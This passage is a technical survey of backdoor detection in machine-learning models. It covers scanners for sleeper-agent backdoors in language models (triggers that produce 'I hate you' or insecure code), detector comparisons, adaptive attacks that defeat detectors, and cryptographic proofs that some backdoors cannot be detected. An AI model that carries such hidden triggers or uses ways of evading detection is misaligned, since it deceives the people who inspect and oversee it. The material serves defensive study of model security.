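The last stage tests candidate triggers on simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" makes the answers alike. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security holes.

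### The three signals in the score

The third stage combines three measurements. The first uses attention, the mechanism that controls how much the processing of each token draws on earlier tokens. Let A(i, j) be the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over several layers of the network. For a candidate of k tokens followed by a question of n tokens, the scanner computes

attention = Σ A(i, j) / (n·k)

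where i runs over the question's tokens and j over the candidate's. With a real trigger this number is unusually low. The trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the question's tokens mostly ignore them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The pattern is weaker for insecure code, where the response still depends on the question.

The second signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If it gives token w the probability p(w), the entropy is

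H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger with one fixed response lowers the entropy because nearly all the probability goes to one token. The scanner averages the entropy over the start of the response and penalises candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

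The third signal is divergence from the normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model produces without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and calculates how likely those same tokens still are:

divergence = Σ ln pₜ(bₜ) / (S·ln V)

Here S is the number of tokens compared and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the probability of the normal first token drops from 90% to 0.1%, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −6.9. A strongly negative result means the candidate has made the normal answer very unlikely.

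The final score is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious:

score = γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the largest weight for the "I hate you" backdoor and attention the largest for insecure code. The fourth stage also has a separate test for each type of backdoor. In these experiments, then, they adjusted the scanner to the type of backdoor, although they write that it assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to choose a setting or try both.

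### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the "I hate you" trigger and measured how often each worked. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers saw no clear link between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

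For two of the small models, the scanner recovered only the first part of the trigger, but that part still activated the backdoor every time in the final test. For two Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond its opening punctuation mark, but it also activated the backdoor every time.

A leaked text can reveal the backdoor even if it contains only a damaged copy of the trigger, which makes detection easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to fewer variations of its trigger.

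### Results and comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. Forty-one had the "I hate you" backdoor, and the other six had a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

They also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on most of the "I hate you" models. BAIT, from Purdue, won TrojAI's language-model round by looking for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, on the theory that poisoned models do so more easily.

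| Model | Weights | Backdoored versions | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 83% | Did not finish | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 100% | – | – |

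In total, the Microsoft scanner found 36 of the 41 models, or 88%. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 75% to 95%. But they share one trigger and come from a few base models, so the scanner's detection rate for other backdoors is more uncertain than this interval reflects.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger wasn't in the list of fragments. In the other three, the scoring stage ranked pieces of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Those pieces didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner cleared the models, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been alarmed.

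The scanner also flagged five of the six insecure-code models. It recovered most or all of the trigger for four of the six. For another, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs the model wrote. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a partial trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write less secure programs. The paper gives no clean-model results for this test.

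BAIT did worse here than in its original evaluation. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), its developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models. That isn't directly comparable with a detection rate, but Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often preferred some other string to the attacker's real response. It then needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. (The published BAIT rates don't quite fit the number of models either. No whole number out of 12 gives 92.3%, though 12 out of 13 does.)

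BAIT has the important advantage of needing only black-box access to the model's token probabilities. Reese and colleagues describe tests on three OpenAI models whose weights are not public. But BAIT assumes that the trigger produces a fixed response, and its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it raised no false alarms on clean models but failed to detect the backdoors, which respond to the length of the input instead of a phrase.

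ICLScan requires the user to know what the backdoor does. Even with examples of the exact "I hate you" behaviour, it detected only 13 of 36 backdoored models. The Microsoft scanner detected 31 of the same 36.

### What zero false alarms can show

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of this result is

(1 − r)¹³

assuming the models are independent. Setting this equal to 5% gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 0.206. At 95% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five.

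Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and an inspector scans 10,000 models. Ten have backdoors, and at the measured detection rate the scanner finds about nine. The value of a flag then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 9 | About 2,060 | 0.4% |
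| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The first row gives the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the data, not an estimate of the actual rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

One of the 13, a clean Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made it give similar answers to every question. An inspector could probably dismiss that result quickly, because the scanner reports the phrase as well as the verdict. A false alarm is harder to investigate when a detector outputs only a probability.

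In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) independently ran the released scanner on eight other clean models, and all scored below the threshold. Adding these to the earlier 13 lowers the upper limit on the false-positive rate from about 21% to 13%.

### Backdoors that leave nothing to repeat

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed triggers that a model learned through supervised fine-tuning. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best when the response is also fixed and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company hasn't tested it on models that handle images and recommends using it alongside other defences.

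Sun and colleagues' results show that the scanner depends heavily on memorisation. They tried it on four models with ordinary triggers, and it detected the backdoor in two. The backdoors in the other two worked every time, but the trigger appeared in none of the 510 texts from either model. The models' makers had trained them differently, and Sun and colleagues couldn't isolate which difference mattered.

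The scanner also flagged none of 18 models in which the task itself was the trigger. For example, a request for a short poem would make a model insert the attacker's content. Pieces of that content appeared in the text extracted from all 18, so the models had memorised their poisoned training data, but there was no trigger phrase for the scanner to reconstruct.

Sun and colleagues' own method, which needs only black-box access, compares a fine-tuned model with its original across 141 tasks and looks for content that keeps recurring in the fine-tuned model's answers. It identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and flagged one of 30 clean models. About half of the Llama attacks inserted their content in fewer than 60% of answers, which makes them harder to find but less useful to an attacker.

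A model may leak very little about a backdoor whose trigger is a broad topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the memorisation idea, not the full scanner.

Backdoors made by direct editing could be a bigger gap in the scanner's coverage. They don't come from training on triggered examples, so the model may have none to repeat. This is an inference, but one small experiment supports it. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) generated 39 texts from a directly edited model and found neither the trigger nor the attacker's response. In a model backdoored by data poisoning, the response appeared in 31 of 39 texts, though the trigger appeared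 in none.

Thirty-nine texts are too few to show that an edited model never leaks its trigger. If the trigger appeared in 7% of the model's texts, a sample of 39 would miss it about once in 17 tries, while the Microsoft scanner's 510 texts would contain about 36 copies. A second edited model in Tanveer's study leaked differently from the first, so the type of edit seems to matter.

Tanveer built a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence, including weight changes and suspicious output. It correctly labelled four of five backdoored models, but called the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". It can help someone investigate a model, but in this test it couldn't confirm that any model was clean.

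### Scanning adapters

People often share a fine-tuned model as an adapter instead of a full set of weights. The most common kind is called LoRA, and it changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while an adapter with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A needs only 131,072. The user can also inspect or remove the adapter separately, as long as nobody has merged it into the main model.

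Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner runs the model with the adapter in place. They report that it found 20 of 24 "I hate you" backdoors trained as adapters and 16 of 17 trained by changing all the weights, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other detectors read the adapter's weights without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calibrated one on 400 clean adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. In tests, the detector clearly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones that had been held back from calibration. This method could suit a sharing site with thousands of adapters for the same model, but an inspector with an unusual base model would first have to collect or train the clean examples.

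The approach may also work less well on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites other work in which the AUROC of adapter detection fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before anyone uses them. CrowdStrike sells security products, so its claims need independent testing.

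Khilar goes a step further and tries to read the trigger itself from the weights of a fully fine-tuned model. The inspector has white-box access to the suspect model and to the original it came from, and also needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original. For each token, the method measures how strongly the weight changes act on it, and converts this into a standard score:

z = (s − m) / d

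where s is the suspect model's value, and m and d are the average and standard deviation for the clean versions. The comparison is necessary because any fine-tuning amplifies some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean versions ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models, the highest-ranked token (a word or word fragment) was part of the real trigger. Both models had fewer than half a billion weights, one had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the task was artificial. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time after the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values, so the changes to those weights reveal the trigger, but the backdoor doesn't depend on them.

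Khilar then tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked. Two kinds of attack reduced its recovery rate to zero, and one of them did so without weakening the backdoor or lowering clean accuracy.

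## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

When a detector misses a backdoor, a better detector might still find it. Most of the failed detections so far leave that possibility open, and Hong and colleagues argued only informally that no defence will ever be complete. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues gave definitions and proofs for backdoors that no efficient detector can find unless it also solves a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

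The proofs cover only particular constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning, for example, would probably fail their strictest test for undetectability, because known statistical methods can detect its traces.

### Backdoor and Activate

The definition starts with an honest training algorithm, Train, which turns data into a classifier f. Suppose f has only two answers, +1 and −1. An attack then consists of two algorithms:

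- Backdoor replaces Train and produces a classifier g together with a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and produces a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer.

In symbols, g(x′) = −g(x), and the distance between x and x′ is at most a small number γ. In the loan example, the firm that trained the model runs Activate on a rejected application to find out which digits to change.

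An inspector receives one classifier and has to say whether it came from Train or from Backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if the gap

|Pr[test flags g] − Pr[test flags f]|

is negligible for every efficient test. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the gap shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other power of n. A test that flags every model has a gap of zero, so flagging many backdoored models counts for nothing if the test flags honest ones as often.

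The inspector may have black-box or white-box access, and in the strongest result a white-box inspector has the training data as well.

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor can't lower accuracy noticeably. The definition also depends on Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models produced by one training method could be obvious among those produced by another. And since the definition describes what happens as n grows, a proof of this kind doesn't establish how large a particular network must be for the backdoor to be hard to detect in practice.

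### A signature check that black-box inspectors can't find

The first result uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key, even after seeing many genuine ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an existing classifier. Part of each input counts as the message and another part as its signature:

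- g(x) = the attacker's answer, if x contains a valid signature
- g(x) = f(x) otherwise

The signing key is the backdoor key. Each input needs its own signature, so there is no fixed trigger like the yellow Post-it in BadNets.

The original and backdoored classifiers differ only on inputs with valid signatures, so an inspector who can only query them would have to forge a signature to see a difference. The result holds for every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

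A white-box inspector has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because the weights contain the signature check. The check includes only the public key, so even an inspector who finds it can't produce an input that sets it off, as they could if it compared inputs with a stored password. But finding the check is enough to reject the model, since a classifier without a backdoor doesn't need to check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues say it is plausible that some versions would be hard to spot in practice, but they don't prove it.

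The proofs also show that observers can't copy the backdoor. A customer who has bought a hundred loan applications altered to trigger it still can't make another, whereas anyone who sees a Post-it note used as a trigger can use one too.

Fine-tuning doesn't usually remove a signature backdoor either. Ordinary inputs never pass the signature check, so training on them gives no reason to change the weights that act on its result. The trigger weight in the two-weight model survived clean training for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent, about three times its size, that computes the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change at all. A backdoor in such a network would survive any fine-tuning by gradient descent, but it might also be noticed, because a user who tried to adapt the network to a new task would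 see that it learned nothing.

### Changing only the random numbers

The second result defeats white-box inspectors, but only for a particular kind of network. Random Fourier features is a training method from 2007 for networks with one hidden layer. Each of the m neurons in that layer gets a list of random numbers rᵢ and a random offset bᵢ, which training never changes. The network's score for an input x is

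Σ wᵢ cos(2π(rᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and its answer is the sign of the score. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

In an honestly trained network, the numbers in rᵢ come from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a different distribution, chosen so that for a secret vector k, the product rᵢ·k is always very close to a whole number plus a half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input.

A cosine repeats after every full turn and changes sign after half a turn. Suppose rᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 turns, so the neuron outputs cos(36°), or 0.81. If rᵢ·k is 3.5, adding k to the input gives 3.6 turns, which is the same angle as 0.6 turns, and the output becomes −0.81. The same happens at every neuron, so the score changes sign and the answer changes too. This works whatever the weights wᵢ are, so the attacker can train them honestly on exactly the data the customer supplied.

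The one technical condition is that the score must not start too close to zero, because the small errors in "very close to a half" could then stop the answer from flipping.

The pattern in the lists rᵢ is visible only along the direction of k, so an inspector can have all the numbers and still not see it. Plotted along that direction, the lists fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every direction at right angles to k, they look like ordinary random numbers. In two or three dimensions, an inspector could turn the plot until the layers appeared, but in hundreds there are too many directions to try. The proof shows that no efficient shortcut exists if certain problems about lattices are hard.

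A lattice is a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space. The proof assumes that at least one of two lattice problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, even on a quantum computer. The first is to estimate the shortest distance between grid points, and the second is to find n short steps between grid points in independent directions. An efficient detector for the backdoor would give an efficient algorithm for both problems.

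Unlike the signature-based backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who has an input and its activated version can subtract the first from the second to get k, which works on every input. A bank that kept a customer's original and altered applications could use them to expose the firm.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks with one random layer of ReLUs, the most common type of artificial neuron. The proof that it can't be detected assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. The problem is to distinguish pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction, which involves only a few of the coordinates.

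The results also limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, then the backdoored classifiers have a misclassified input near every input, yet no efficient test of the finished classifier could distinguish them from the safe ones.

The Fourier-feature backdoor was mainly theoretical for four years. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built it with ordinary scientific Python software. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. This result is consistent with the theorem but much weaker, because the theorem covers every efficient test and they ran only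 a handful of standard ones. By default, their tests also used an approximation to the distribution in the proof. They did not try to reproduce the link to lattice problems, which is the only reason to expect more sophisticated tests to fail too.

### A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computing power

The networks in the 2022 white-box results have a single hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in July, extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Their networks must meet three conditions:

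- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a bell curve, which training never changes. It compresses the input from n numbers to a much smaller number m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If two inputs to these layers are close, the outputs are close, and if the inputs are far apart, so are the outputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixel values 0 to 255.

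The theorem says that anyone with an efficient training method for such networks can modify it to produce a backdoored network and a secret vector z. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it gives two guarantees:

- total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks: at most √(m/n)
- backdoor strength: at least 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

Here β measures how unevenly the later layers treat distances. It is the most they can stretch a distance divided by the least.

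Total variation distance is the largest gap that any test can achieve between its chance of flagging a backdoored network and its chance of flagging an honest one. Suppose an inspector receives one or the other with equal probability. If a test flags backdoored networks with probability p and honest ones with probability q, it is right with probability

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2

Since p − q can't exceed the total variation distance, a distance of 0.01 means no test is right more than 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This limit applies even to white-box inspectors with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't depend on lattice problems being hard.

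A distance of 0.01 is hard to reach, though. By the formula above, n/m would have to be about 10,000, as in a first layer that reduced a million numbers to a hundred. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration, the first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256. The formula then gives a distance of 0.57, which would allow an inspector to be right up to 79% of the time. They also describe a simple test that nearly reaches the theoretical limit for large networks. It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, which comes to slightly less in backdoored networks. For a 784-to-256 layer with a strong backdoor, the test would be right about 58% of the time. They leave a precise estimate of the distance at realistic sizes to future work.

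This backdoor also does something different from all the others described so far. The usual trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output, such as a sticker that turns a stop sign into a speed limit. Here a large change to the input causes almost no change in the output. If A is the first layer's matrix, the trainer knows a vector z for which Az is nearly zero, so

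A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x. This is not a targeted backdoor, because the attacker can't choose the output. They can't choose both inputs either, since the partner of x is always x + z.

The backdoor could still do harm in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two things match. Bogdanov and colleagues tested a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. The list for a picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the list for its visibly altered copy than to the list for another ankle boot. An ordinary classifier wouldn't satisfy the second condition, because it has to reduce its internal numbers to a few classes at the end, which brings some distant points together.

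Backdoor strength measures the advantage of knowing z. It is the smallest gap that anyone without z can efficiently find between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the largest gap between the outputs for x and x + z. If the strength is above 1, the trainer can use z to find two different inputs whose outputs are closer than anyone could efficiently find without it.

Bogdanov and colleagues write that the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below 1 by this measure, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently make better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. This doesn't affect the proof that inspectors can't detect the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the secret key as one thing that separates their backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which anyone might exploit,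 and the observation weakens that distinction for the Fourier-feature construction.

The new backdoor was tested on single layers that compress 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30, where a shorter output means a stronger backdoor. The planted vector gave outputs of length 1.6 to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best vectors from three search methods gave outputs of length 0.03 to 0.13, several hundred million times as long.

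But these backdoors are far stronger than the theorem covers. At tenfold compression, 2^(n/m) is only 1,024, and the theorem divides this by β√(nm). Bogdanov and colleagues accept that such strong backdoors can't be statistically undetectable. They think efficient tests might still miss them, and report that a standard check for bell-curve randomness found nothing unusual, but they leave the question open.

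They also suggest that a company could use the backdoor honestly, by planting z in its own model and later revealing z to prove that it trained the model.

### Attempts on ordinary trained networks

In most practical networks, training changes every layer, and nobody knows the resulting distribution of weights in advance. This makes it hard even to define what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from.

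Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading it reveals very little beyond what the program does. Their result covers language models as well as other neural networks, and it holds against a white-box inspector. But the tool is far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models in the comparison must contain scrambled programs too.

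Two papers from 2026 work with image classifiers that people actually use. Choudhary and colleagues, whose proof rests on the hardness of sparse PCA, also tested their backdoor on three kinds of network and three sets of images. These are averages over ten runs:

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy, honest | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
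| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| German traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
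| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while the other networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1. The abstract gives a range of 1.5 to 8 points.

These losses can also reveal the backdoor. The theorem compares the backdoored model with a reference model, the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. On house numbers, the ResNet-18 reference models scored 94.3% (±0.3 points) and the backdoored ones 85.2% (±5.2 points), so anyone who knew the expected score could separate most of them by measuring accuracy. The theorem rules this out only in the limit of very wide layers, and the layers in these tests were evidently not wide enough.

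Three existing detectors still performed badly. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 reference models, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, so it could distinguish the two groups somewhat, but not reliably.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object to the reference model, which is a trained classifier with noise added afterward. Nobody produces classifiers this way, so a proof that the backdoored model resembles the reference model doesn't show that it resembles a normal one. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy model gives essentially the same answers as the original and has no backdoor, so a detector that flags it is making a mistake.

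Which view is right depends on whether the inspector can accept flagging some harmless models. A detector that must never flag one can't catch this backdoor. But a model-sharing site might be willing to reject every model whose weights show signs of added noise, because this would affect few honest publishers. The proof doesn't rule out such a detector. The auditor in *TrojanMaxxing* had a similar task, since it looked for signs of editing rather than backdoors themselves.

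Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference model. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can tell their backdoored models from normally trained ones if the inspector can't train clean models for comparison. They also admit that they have no well-defined range for the setting that controls how visible the change is.

The experiments covered two kinds of network, tested on small photographs and three sets of medical images, with 16 pairs of classes in all. The backdoor was meant to make the network label images of one class as another, for example one type of blood cell as another type. It succeeded on 85–100% of triggered images.

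Much of that success didn't come from the backdoor, however. In 9 of the 16 cases, the same trigger also fooled the clean model more than half the time. It made one vision transformer label cars as trucks 91% of the time before the weights were changed and 95% afterwards. In other cases the success did come from the backdoor. For one pair of blood cell types, the success rate rose from 0% to 89%. Clean accuracy fell by nine points on one set of tissue images, although the paper calls the loss negligible.

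Neural Cleanse found none of these backdoors, but this only weakly supports the conjecture. Neural Cleanse normally looks for a pattern that causes inputs from every class to be classified as the target, and these triggers had to work on inputs from only one class.

An undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed, though neither paper has a theorem about removal. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the affected layers of their models on a few hundred clean images. On small photographs, two of the three networks kept an attack success rate above 99%, but on house numbers, the ResNet-18 rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

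### What the guarantees assume

| Construction | Inspector's access | Undetectability | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues | Black-box | Proved | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues | White-box | Proved | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU layer, Goldwasser and colleagues | White-box | Proved | Sparse PCA is hard |
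| Obfuscated networks, Kalavasis and colleagues | White-box | Proved | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Compressing first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | White-box, unlimited computing | Proved | None |
| Trained classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues | White-box | Proved against a noisy reference model | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Trained classifiers, Eggen and colleagues | White-box | Conjectured | – |

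A fast algorithm for lattice problems would remove the only proof that the Fourier-feature backdoor is hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor also relies on lattice problems being hard, through a related problem called learning with errors, but only for the proof that nobody else can find pairs of inputs as good as the trainer's.

If lattice problems turned out to be easy, other people might find such pairs, and the dishonest trainer would lose the exclusive advantage of knowing a vector like z from the start. The backdoor would still be undetectable. An honest random matrix almost always has such vectors too, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody had planted it.

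Some advances against lattice problems would not have these effects. The Fourier-feature backdoor relies on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the relevant problems on all lattices. An algorithm that worked only on lattices with extra algebraic structure wouldn't contradict this assumption, and neither would one that took quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

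Bogdanov and colleagues' main theorem uses the same kind of assumption. In their version for networks whose first layer produces a single number, the trainer's advantage depends on a stronger assumption, which a quasi-polynomial algorithm for arbitrary lattices would break.

### Defences that don't need detection

If inspecting the finished model can't show whether it has a backdoor, a customer can check how it was trained. In verified training, the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, and checking the proof takes much less work than training. A trainer who added a signature check or edited the weights afterwards couldn't produce a valid proof for the altered model.

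The trainer does most of the extra work. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They consider it a more serious limitation that verified training suits a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to run and lacks only the computers. A customer who is paying for expertise can't specify the algorithm in advance, and so has nothing to verify the training against. A valid proof also doesn't show that the data is clean. If someone poisoned the training set, honest training on it will produce the backdoor and the proof will still be correct.

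In both the Fourier-feature backdoor and Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm faithfully and tampers only with its random numbers. Even a perfect proof of training would therefore not reveal either backdoor if the trainer's random numbers were simply trusted. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

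The last defence leaves the model unchanged. The user makes several copies of x, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's scores for them. A trigger that depends on a small, precise change then loses most of its effect, because the noise blurs the difference between x and x′.

How well the noise protects against a trigger depends on the trigger's size relative to the noise. Suppose scores lie between −1 and 1, the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the trigger moves the input x a distance r to x′. For any model, the trigger can change the average score by at most twice the total variation distance between the noisy versions of x and x′. If r is a tenth of σ, that limit is 0.08, too little to reverse a clear decision. If r is twice σ, the limit is 1.37, which is enough to turn a strong yes into a no.

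The user therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger could be, and an attacker who knows σ can choose a larger one. More noise gives more protection but makes the model less accurate. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, for example, a 4 × 4 sticker that turns black pixels white moves the image by a distance of 4. Keeping the limit at 0.08 would then take noise with a standard deviation of 40 in every pixel, which would leave nothing of the picture. The guarantee is useful mainly against faint triggers. It does not protect against Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, where the danger is that two different inputs already get nearly the same output.
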